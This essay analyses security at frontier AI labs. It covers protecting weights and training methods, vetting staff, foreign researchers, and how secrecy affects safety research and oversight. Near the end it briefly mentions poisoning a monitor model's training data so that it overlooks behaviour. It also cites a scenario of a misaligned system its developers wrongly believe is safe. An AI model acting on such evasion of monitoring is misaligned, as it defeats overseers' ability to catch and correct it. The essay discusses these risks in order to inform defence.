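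Six months is also a long time if AI is speeding up research. A lab that waited for clear proof that its model could do research alone would finish the move after building the model it wanted to protect, and perhaps the next one too. Executives would have to order the move early, based on a forecast, knowing that it will slow them down and that their competitors may not follow.

A lab could put hardware limits on the data leaving any cluster that holds an unreleased model, and require two people to make any copy of the weights, without waiting for 2028. Neither measure needs a new kind of chip or a windowless building. They could stop some of a state's many routine operations, though not a top-priority one.

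## Can algorithmic secrets be kept at all?

A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of model weights for years does not protect an idea. At 100 kilobits per second, a one-page description of a new training method takes about a quarter of a second to send. The thief may not even need the connection, since an employee can remember the method and explain it in person.

Methods also leave with departing staff. A lab can cancel a stolen password, but it can't make a former employee forget.

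### Forty-four ways to lose an idea

RAND's report on algorithmic secrets came from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten remotely on their own schedules, and RAND interviewed eight experts individually. They judged which methods of theft each class of attacker could carry out and how well each security level would stop them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of stealing algorithmic secrets. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and added six: getting staff to reveal things in conversation, exploiting former employees, watching a lab from outside, watching it from inside, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model gives secrets away. Five of the six involve what people say or what someone can see or hear.

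The participants worried most about human sources, including recruited spies and loyal employees who say too much at a conference or a party. They thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. So a lab can reduce much of the risk without help from an intelligence agency.

Some ideas are also visible in the product. RAND's example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Competitors could easily notice the concept and work out how to copy it, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model. Security can't do much to protect visible ideas once the model is on sale.

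The labs' own AI tools are a newer problem. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another team, or to an intruder using a stolen account. A lab that gives each employee access to only some of its secrets has to restrict its AI agents in the same way.

### What each level asks of researchers

The main defence is compartmentalization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a secret method for training models cheaply, and she needs to know how well that method works with different kinds of data.

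| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What a thief gets by taking over her account |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the full recipe | Secrets from every team |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
| ISL3 | An authorized member of the other team writes a summary without the technical details, and the system logs the transfer | The same, with a risk that unusual requests set off an alarm |
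| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her copy | The same, and investigators can trace a leaked copy |
| ISL5 | She doesn't know who is on the other team, and staff hand over the summary on a physical drive | Her own compartment at most, and only from inside a secure building |

ISL3 would feel familiar to someone from a defence contractor. Staff can't use their own devices for research or plug in external drives, and software flags unusual behaviour.

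The ISL4 rules cover researchers' private lives as well as their work. Researchers must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel and let the company review their publications. Guards may search them when they leave secure areas. They can work remotely only from a few approved offices, and they can't use an outside company's AI coding assistant on sensitive work.

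ISL5 bans remote work on secret methods, requires government clearance or its equivalent, and may require people to live on site. Researchers on the most sensitive projects belong to one compartment at a time. RAND concedes that this separation is particularly difficult in AI, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas.

The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, and about the importance of compartments and watching for disloyal staff. They disagreed about soundproofed rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought they were essential against a state. Intelligence veterans have seen more attacks by states, but they are used to organizations that can tolerate working slowly.

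The other dispute was over productivity. Both sides accepted that security was needed and that strict measures would slow work down, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the lost productivity. RAND doesn't try to settle this. Its report lists only one of the 20 participants as an expert in AI research, so it is a better guide to how thieves work than to how much the defences would slow a lab down.

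### What is a year of secrets worth?

If better methods divide the computing power needed for a given result by *g* each year, then a rival whose methods are *t* years behind needs *g*^*t* times as much computing power for the same result. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, *g* is 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A tenfold advantage then takes 2.2 years of unshared progress.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the eight-month figure, gives a central estimate of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a sixfold improvement a year, with a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Aschenbrenner assumes a little over threefold a year.

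| Estimate | Yearly gain | Unshared progress needed for 10× | For 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14.3 months | 1.8× | 4.0 years | 7.9 years |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8× | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Aschenbrenner's trend | 3.2× | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Aschenbrenner claims in Situational Awareness that algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. Based on his trend for algorithmic progress, a lead that large would require American labs to keep all their advances secret for two to four years while Chinese labs find nothing comparable.

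The current lead suggests a much smaller figure. RAND estimates that computing power for training grows about fivefold a year, so chips and methods together improve by a factor of about 14 a year. At that rate, a seven-month lead amounts to a factor of about 4.7. America's advantage in chips accounts for some of this, so secret methods probably account for less than fivefold. The estimate is rough, because distillation lets Chinese labs catch up on test scores without knowing the methods.

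Anthropic's recent statements support Aschenbrenner's view that methods matter as much as chips. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms, and that most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Kaplan went further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

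If strong models need less computing power than outsiders assumed, more thieves could use a stolen method. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that developers whose computing power nobody monitors may already be close to building dangerous systems. A reply points out that McCandlish was talking about most Claude models, so the largest could have used more computing power.

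Other evidence suggests that chips matter more than secrets. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. But it also found that some companies get much more out of the same computing power than others, mostly with smaller models. Its data end in March 2025 and its main results use one test, so it can't contradict what Anthropic reports about 2026. It also counts help from "teacher" models as part of a company's secret sauce, and a rival can get some of that help by distillation.

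The value of a method can also depend on the thief's own computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique multiplies training efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If the benefit grows steadily in between, a thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power would get about a threefold gain instead of the leader's fourfold gain. That is a modest reduction, and a shortage of chips would hurt the thief more in other ways.

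Progress is also more uneven than averages suggest. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch from an older network design to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gains in efficiency at 2023 levels of computing power. By that estimate, the switch alone increased efficiency about 350-fold. If there is another idea that important, keeping it secret would matter far more than protecting a year of small improvements. But Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and nobody knows how long they could have kept it secret.

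### How long do secrets last?

Aschenbrenner's best evidence that companies can keep ideas secret comes from trading firms such as Jane Street. People in the business told him that an hour's conversation could wipe out a firm's advantage, yet the firms stay ahead.

Trading firms don't always keep their secrets, though. In April 2024, Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, Millennium, accusing them of taking a valuable strategy for trading Indian options. The defendants denied it, and the two sides settled that December. Trading firms also often pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, but California, where most of the leading labs are, doesn't enforce most agreements of this kind. Jane Street could also sue its competitor in an American court, where a lawsuit would be much less useful against a lab in Beijing.

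Hiring is a legal way to acquire know-how. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. That is hearsay, but in early 2025 ByteDance did recruit Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, to lead AI research. A new hire who takes no documents and keeps every promise of confidentiality still knows which approaches are a waste of time.

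Rivals may also find the same idea themselves. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which could do much the same, and published its method. Seven months before R1's release, Aschenbrenner's essay had named reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error technique behind such models, among the breakthroughs that America could still deny to China.

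Less visible methods probably stay secret longer. Anthropic still thinks it has something to protect. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

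Old secrets also lose value as everyone's methods improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that a few unusually wasteful models drive this result. If the true figure is at least half the lower estimate, last year's methods aren't worth much to a thief trying to reach the frontier.

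Rediscovery limits what security can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals would find each idea on their own after an average of 12 months, and that each person who knows it has a 2% chance per year of taking it to a rival.

| People who know each idea | Average time before one of them takes it to a rival | Average time before rivals have it by either route | Value at a halving every 8 months |
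|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 days | 17 days | 1.1× |
| 50 | 12 months | 6 months | 1.7× |
| 10 | 5 years | 10 months | 2.4× |
| Any number, with perfect security | Never | 12 months | 2.8× |

Cutting the number of people who know a secret from a thousand to fifty gains more than five months, nearly half of what perfect security would gain. Aschenbrenner thinks this is feasible because only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. Going from fifty people to ten gains another four months, but even perfect security doesn't come close to providing a tenfold advantage. With ten people knowing each secret, a lab would have that advantage only if rivals needed four years to discover the secret themselves.

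This supports using ISL3's formal compartments for most methods. ISL4 and ISL5 make more sense for a rare idea that outsiders can't see in the product and probably wouldn't discover for years. But a lab may not recognize such an idea until many of its employees have heard about it.

If AI agents do most of the research, fewer people will need to know each method, so fewer could take it to a competitor such as ByteDance. But the methods would then be in the agents' files, and perhaps in their weights, so a single theft could reveal many of them at once.

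### Did a secret about graphite stop the German bomb?

Aschenbrenner's historical case for secrecy is the race to build the atomic bomb. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, in New York, found that graphite might work. His colleague Leo Szilard urged him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly measured graphite as unsuitable. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce, and never got a reactor working. Situational Awareness calls the reliance on heavy water a "decisive wrong path" that doomed the German project, and suggests that Fermi's result could have corrected the mistake.

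Historians have good reasons to doubt that it was decisive. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) describes how another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realized that impurities could explain Bothe's result. The army's weapons office knew that purer graphite might work, but thought it would be too expensive and expected to get heavy water from Norway. In early 1942 the army concluded that nuclear weapons wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the project.

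A reactor would also have been only the first step toward a bomb. The American project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Germany never attempted anything on that scale. Fermi's silence may have delayed the Germans somewhat, but they probably would not have built a bomb even if he had published.

Szilard's campaign also shows how hard it is to keep a secret that several groups can discover. In 1939 he asked the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to hold back evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. Joliot-Curie refused and published it in April, and two groups of German scientists alerted their government the same month. An American AI lab is in a similar position to Szilard's if it keeps a method secret and another American lab publishes it.

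A halt in publication can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

### The spy at Los Alamos

By then the Americans had imposed much stricter secrecy. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, stood on an isolated plateau in New Mexico behind fences and guards. The army censored the scientists' mail and restricted their travel. These conditions were close to what RAND describes at ISL5.

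General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what their own work required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to let scientists there talk more freely, because they needed one another's ideas to solve hard problems. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team in 1944, benefited from this openness. In June 1945, weeks before the first nuclear test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist at the laboratory, was also passing on secrets, and neither knew the other was a spy.

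Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, after British investigators questioned him. By then the Soviets had tested a close copy of the American bomb. Stricter limits on what each scientist knew might have reduced what Fuchs could tell them, but might also have delayed the American bomb. An AI lab would face the same tradeoff between secrecy and speed if it put its best researchers in separate buildings.

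The theft was valuable, but the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until August 1949, four years after Fuchs described the design. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying. He stresses the shortage of uranium, which stolen documents couldn't fix.

Losing two or three years would still be an enormous setback in the race Aschenbrenner describes, where he hopes for a lead of one to two years. So the case supports his fear of spies more than his confidence that government secrecy can stop them. Chips are the scarce material in AI, so the uranium shortage also supports the argument for export controls.

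## Who should be allowed to work in the labs?

British officials checked Klaus Fuchs's background several times before he went to Los Alamos. They knew the German authorities had once reported him as a communist, but they let him work on the bomb anyway. US Army intelligence made the opposite mistake in 1940, when it advised against employing Enrico Fermi or Leo Szilard on secret work. Neither man was an American citizen at the time, and two years later they helped build the first nuclear reactor.

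One bad hire can give away an AI lab's secrets, but a lab that turns away too many good researchers will slow down, and some of them will go to work for its rivals.

### What a security clearance involves

To apply for a US security clearance, a person needs a sponsor for a particular job, either a government agency or a company the government has approved to do classified work. The candidate fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview people who know the candidate. An official then weighs the results against 13 guidelines, including ones on foreign influence and money troubles. People who pass are still monitored and can see only the classified information their work requires.

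*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that an ordinary commercial check usually covers only criminal records and past employment. Government investigators can also look into foreign travel, patterns of mental health treatment and social media, and may use a polygraph. If a lab has cleared staff, the government can also share classified warnings with them about spies targeting the lab's work.

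With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a security clearance. A law requiring one for all frontier research would therefore exclude nearly every foreign researcher, even if it never mentioned nationality.

Clearances also miss spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, passed two polygraph tests during that time. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council illustrated part of the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to how labs could report their own risks, accepts that even world-class vetting can't eliminate insider risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

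### What a private employer may do

A private lab has fewer powers to vet candidates than the government does. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from giving polygraph tests, and a lab can't search intelligence files. State laws add other limits. In California, according to Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* in Just Security, a lab that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company would have to show a suspected spy what it knew.

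Federal law also forbids discrimination based on national origin. A lab would clearly break it by refusing to hire anyone of Chinese origin, including Chinese Americans, and would probably break it by refusing only Chinese citizens while hiring other foreigners. The law has exceptions for some security requirements that the government imposes, so a lab would face much less legal risk following a government rule than one of its own.

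Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government investigate candidates for sensitive jobs, keep the secret evidence and give the lab only a recommendation. That would avoid the disclosure problem, but someone could lose their career because of secret evidence. People who lose a government clearance usually receive a statement of the reasons and can appeal. Lab employees should have at least that protection, particularly because the evidence may be wrong.

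### Five levels of trust

The SL5 Task Force has designed a private substitute for clearances. Thiergart and colleagues describe how it would work:

1. The lab gives every job one of five "sensitivity levels" (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on its access to protected models and critical security systems. It reviews the levels every year.
2. The employee fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form. The lab checks the answers using only sources that a private company may lawfully consult.
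3. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews the employee and people who can vouch for them.
4. The employee signs an agreement whose restrictions depend on the level.
5. The lab monitors the employee and repeats the checks, every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also repeats them after a warning sign or a move to a more sensitive job.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
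|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, with periodic checks of criminal records and computer accounts | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Giving notice of travel, and two-person approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5 | Interviews, and intensive monitoring of work on compartmentalized systems | Special rules for people who look after the weights, and restrictions after they leave |

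The repeated checks are the most useful part, because someone can be honest when hired and become a spy later. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk, compares personnel security to an arms race because insiders adapt to whatever the defender does. The SenL-3 limit on second jobs would have applied to Linwei Ding, but he probably would not have reported his Chinese company himself.

The draft reserves SenL-5 for the few people who look after the weights, but it also requires everyone below that level to have an escort in any room with access to the isolated network. Researchers would do their daily work in those rooms, so the lab would have to give hundreds of them SenL-5 or have custodians escort them all day. A later version of the rule, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, mentions only unescorted access to the enclaves that hold the weights. This version makes more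 sense because it covers far fewer people.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that any private scheme is good enough against a leading state. They list the question as unresolved and say labs may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. The Task Force is now working on a second route, in which the government does the investigating, and expects it to give the strongest assurance. The Task Force also hasn't settled how to vet foreigners as thoroughly as Americans, whose pasts a lab can check fairly easily. Vetting foreigners is harder because a lab can't, for example, rely on the Chinese government to disclose whether an applicant works for it.

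### What the labs do now

Labs are hiring many more people to look for spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports hiring counts from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 so far in 2026. OpenAI's hiring rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures cover new hires rather than total staff, and job titles are a poor guide to the quality of the work, but the increase is too large to be just a change in titles.

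Constantin describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. OpenAI has also put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter.

Anthropic told investors that people have applied for its jobs under false identities and that it expects more to try. North Korean operatives have already obtained remote jobs at American companies this way, according to Gekker and colleagues. Meeting applicants in person and checking their documents would stop many impostors and doesn't require the lab to investigate anyone's private life.

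Spies target executives as well as researchers. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says an approach may begin with a business introduction, a drink or a dating app. He wants companies to give staff a way to step in when the boss won't listen. An internal security team may find this difficult because the boss can overrule it.

### How many researchers are foreign?

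No lab publishes the nationalities of its researchers, so all the available figures are proxies. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. This includes people who have since become citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

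The Paulson Institute found that 38% of top AI researchers at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. But many of them worked at universities rather than frontier labs. The best recent figure for a frontier lab is from The Economist, which found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) gives that figure and also mentions a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Lab came from China.

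Probably between 15% and 40% of frontier researchers were educated in China. The share with Chinese citizenship is harder to estimate, because some of these researchers have become American citizens, while other Chinese citizens took all their degrees in the United States and aren't included in the count.

### Exclude or vet?

In 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly considered barring foreign employees at American labs from using frontier models. Khawam and Schnabel write that industry resistance kept the idea out of a June executive order. The same month, an export-control order led Anthropic to briefly cut off its own foreign employees from its two best models, so labs can't dismiss the possibility of a ban.

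Khawam and Schnabel want labs to vet people according to the damage their access could do. For most foreign employees, the lab would check only immigration status and government watch lists. It would look more closely at anyone who uses unreleased models or tests them for dangerous abilities, asking about regular travel to certain countries, contacts with their officials, and business or financial ties. The few people able to copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. The lab would also record employees' prompts to its models and the models' outputs.

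This is close to what defence contractors and chip companies already do. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. Companies therefore keep written plans for who may see what, and the rules for military technology let them consider a person's contacts and conduct as well as nationality.

Even this approach excludes some people because of their nationality. The government's policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese nationals access to controlled military technology. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect labs to keep Chinese nationals out of some work, such as tests that try to get weapons information from a model.

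The case for a broader ban rests partly on real security concerns. A Chinese intelligence service can threaten an employee's parents in China much more easily than parents in Ohio, and Chinese law requires citizens to help the state's intelligence work. The two engineers arrested in the best-known lab cases were foreign nationals, one Chinese and one Saudi. But two people are a tiny sample, and a naturalized American from China may also have parents there.

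To compare the options using invented numbers, suppose that a lab has 2,000 researchers, including 400 Chinese nationals, and that 1 in 500 of the Chinese nationals and 1 in 5,000 of the others works for a foreign intelligence service.

| People with access to a secret | Chance that at least one is a spy |
|---|---|
| 2,000 people, including 400 Chinese nationals | 67% |
| 2,000 people, with no Chinese nationals | 33% |
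| 50 people, including 10 Chinese nationals | 2.8% |
| The same 50, after vetting that catches half of all spies | 1.4% |
| 50 people, with no Chinese nationals and no vetting | 1.0% |

Banning Chinese nationals would halve the risk in a lab where everyone has full access, but the lab would lose about 500 loyal researchers for each spy it removed. Reducing access from 2,000 people to 50 would lower the risk far more, and nobody would have to lose their job. Once access is limited, moderately good vetting reduces the risk nearly as much as a ban. The 33% estimate of the risk under a ban is also probably too low, because an intelligence service that couldn't place Chinese nationals would try harder to recruit Americans. Americans have spied for money before, as the Wisconsin-born CIA officer Aldrich Ames did for the Soviet Union.

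### One insider is enough

A supporter of a ban could reply that even a 1.4% chance is too high when a spy could steal an automated AI researcher. Gekker and colleagues warn that a single compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. An air gap doesn't stop an insider who already works behind it.

The warning applies more to today's labs than to a lab built to the SL5 standard, where the data limit and the two-person rules would make it hard for a lone insider to steal the weights. The insider could still memorize or sabotage a training method.

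A lab could require a government clearance for its custodians, the few dozen people who can copy the weights. In practice, this means hiring US citizens for those jobs. The lab would lose little research talent, because the group is small and looking after the weights is a security job. Researchers who need to know a method could instead go through the graduated vetting that Khawam and Schnabel propose. But this only works if the strictest group stays small, so it matters a great deal whom the Task Force's top level covers.

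### The rocket scientist America sent to China

Qian Xuesen moved from China to the United States in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised the US military during the Second World War and applied for American citizenship in 1949. The following year the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party, and the government took away his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him for about two weeks and then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They sent him to China in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held there.

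Qian went on to lead China's missile programme. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy who knew him, called his removal "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian's biographer Iris Chang, in *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), found no good evidence that he had spied for China.

China would eventually have built missiles without Qian. The Soviet Union supplied it with rockets and designs in the late 1950s, and the first Chinese ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one. Qian might also have gone home for his own reasons. But the five-year delay failed to do what officials wanted, because his value lay more in his ability to organize and solve problems than in any secret he knew.

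A ban on foreign staff at today's labs would repeat this mistake on a larger scale if it applied to people already working there. Many of them know methods that competitors would like, and they would all need new jobs at once. Chinese labs would be an obvious choice for the Chinese staff. Other foreigners might prefer London or Toronto, since China has had little success attracting them. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way.

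### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to fight Chinese economic espionage. In *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. The low conviction rate makes the programme look somewhat worse than it was, because some defendants were still awaiting trial and others were in China, where American courts couldn't reach them.

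The programme had some successes. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology. But prosecutors also pursued academics over undeclared links with China, without accusing them of spying, and many of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT. Xu's case grew out of evidence about a particular operation, and labs that want to catch spies should look for that kind of evidence rather than concentrate on disclosure forms.

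The prosecutions frightened many people who had done nothing wrong. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that in a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving may not go.

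Most top AI researchers who came to the United States from China have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers who had studied in China, were working in the United States in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had gone to Chinese ones. That is close to the roughly 90% of Chinese researchers who have historically stayed long term after coming for doctorates. But one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3. Sheehan and Zhuang don't claim that suspicion drove him away, and such decisions are often personal, but his case shows how much one researcher can matter to a rival.

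A bigger change is that fewer Chinese researchers seem to be coming to the United States in the first place. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* found that the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2% between 2022 and 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Of the NeurIPS authors who took their first degree in China, 69% now work there, up from 57% in 2022, according to 凤凰网.

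Better jobs at Chinese labs probably explain much of this, and American visa rules and suspicion may explain some of the rest. Nearly 60% of the researchers in the Carnegie study took their first degree in China, compared with 13% in the United States. American labs couldn't easily replace the people they turned away under a ban, and each one who joined a Chinese lab instead would shorten the American lead by strengthening a competitor as well as weakening the American labs.

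## What does secrecy cost safety research and public oversight?

Under the full lock-down, even researchers who passed every check would have to keep quiet about their work. Spies would learn less, but so would the outside scientists, regulators and journalists who might notice a danger the lab had missed.

### Guarding the weights without hiding the work

Security limits who can copy a lab's model or get into its computers, while secrecy limits who may know what the lab is doing. Advocates of a lock-down often conflate the two, but a lab can have plenty of one and little of the other. A bank, for example, locks its vault but publishes its accounts. OpenAI did roughly the opposite in 2023, when it failed to keep a hacker out of its internal forum and then didn't tell the public or the FBI.

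Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with some parts redacted. The report explains, claim by claim, why Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals, and it has a section on how the company guards the weights. It identifies one of the models only as "Model 2". None of this would let a spy copy the weights, but outsiders can dispute the reasoning, and METR has already questioned the methodology, according to Mowshowitz.

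A lab can be open about a model and still protect its weights, because people can know a great deal about a model without being able to run it. Training methods are different, because disclosing a method gives it away. Labs also have to keep some facts about their defences secret, such as what sets off an alarm.

### Safety research behind an air gap

Strict security slows safety work even in a lab that hides nothing. Nobody has a general theory of how to make an AI system safe, so many safety researchers experiment on the newest model. They train it in different ways and watch what it does, or they look for holes in the monitoring meant to catch it misbehaving. This work requires wide access to the model that the lab most wants to protect.

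Safety researchers working behind an air gap would have to wait for permission to run experiments or use new tools. They couldn't take much data out, because it might reveal something about the weights, and they would see fewer results from other teams. If the lab didn't trust its newest model to work as a research assistant, they would lose its help, which will matter more as AI does more of the research.

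Capability research would slow down as well, but a fixed delay per experiment most slows research done in small, quick steps. Suppose that a safety experiment on a finished model takes two days, a training experiment takes 20, and each needs an extra day for approval. In 240 working days, the safety team completes 80 experiments instead of 120, a third fewer. The training team completes about 11.4 instead of 12, or 5% fewer. These numbers are invented, and plenty of capability experiments are short too. A lab could avoid some of the delay by approving whole classes of safety experiments in advance.

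Isolating a lab also doesn't stop sabotage through the data it brings in. An enemy could tamper with the training examples for the model's monitor, a weaker AI that checks the model's work for signs of trouble, so that the monitor overlooks certain behaviour. If only a few people may examine the monitor, they are less likely to find the flaw.

### How long outsiders wait

People outside a lab usually can't study a model until the company releases it. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically hears about a new ability three to nine months after it first exists.

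Recent disclosures by the labs fit his guess. On 4 December Anthropic published measurements of three unreleased internal models from August, September and November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders now know roughly how strong these models are but can't test how they behave. The pause in general release that Eadicicco describes, though intended for safety, will lengthen the wait for Anthropic's newest models.

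### How many people check the plan?

Kokotajlo expects the first lab that builds AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to build stronger systems. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and executive-branch officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. The group would consult very few outside experts, because each one could leak the secret.

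He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this group believes is safe. If the system turned out to be aligned, the same few people would have more power than anyone in history, and the rest of society might not know until it was too late.

Mistakes are more likely to be found when more people look for them. Suppose each person who examines a safety plan has an independent 1% chance of spotting a particular fatal flaw. Thirty people would have a 26% chance of finding it between them, and 300 people would have a 95% chance. But insiders aren't independent, because they use the same methods and want the same project to succeed. Thirty insiders may therefore be no more likely to find the flaw than a far smaller group of independent reviewers.

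The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, suggests that outsiders might help safety more than capability, because developers get quick, objective feedback when a system performs badly but can wrongly believe for a long time that it is safe.

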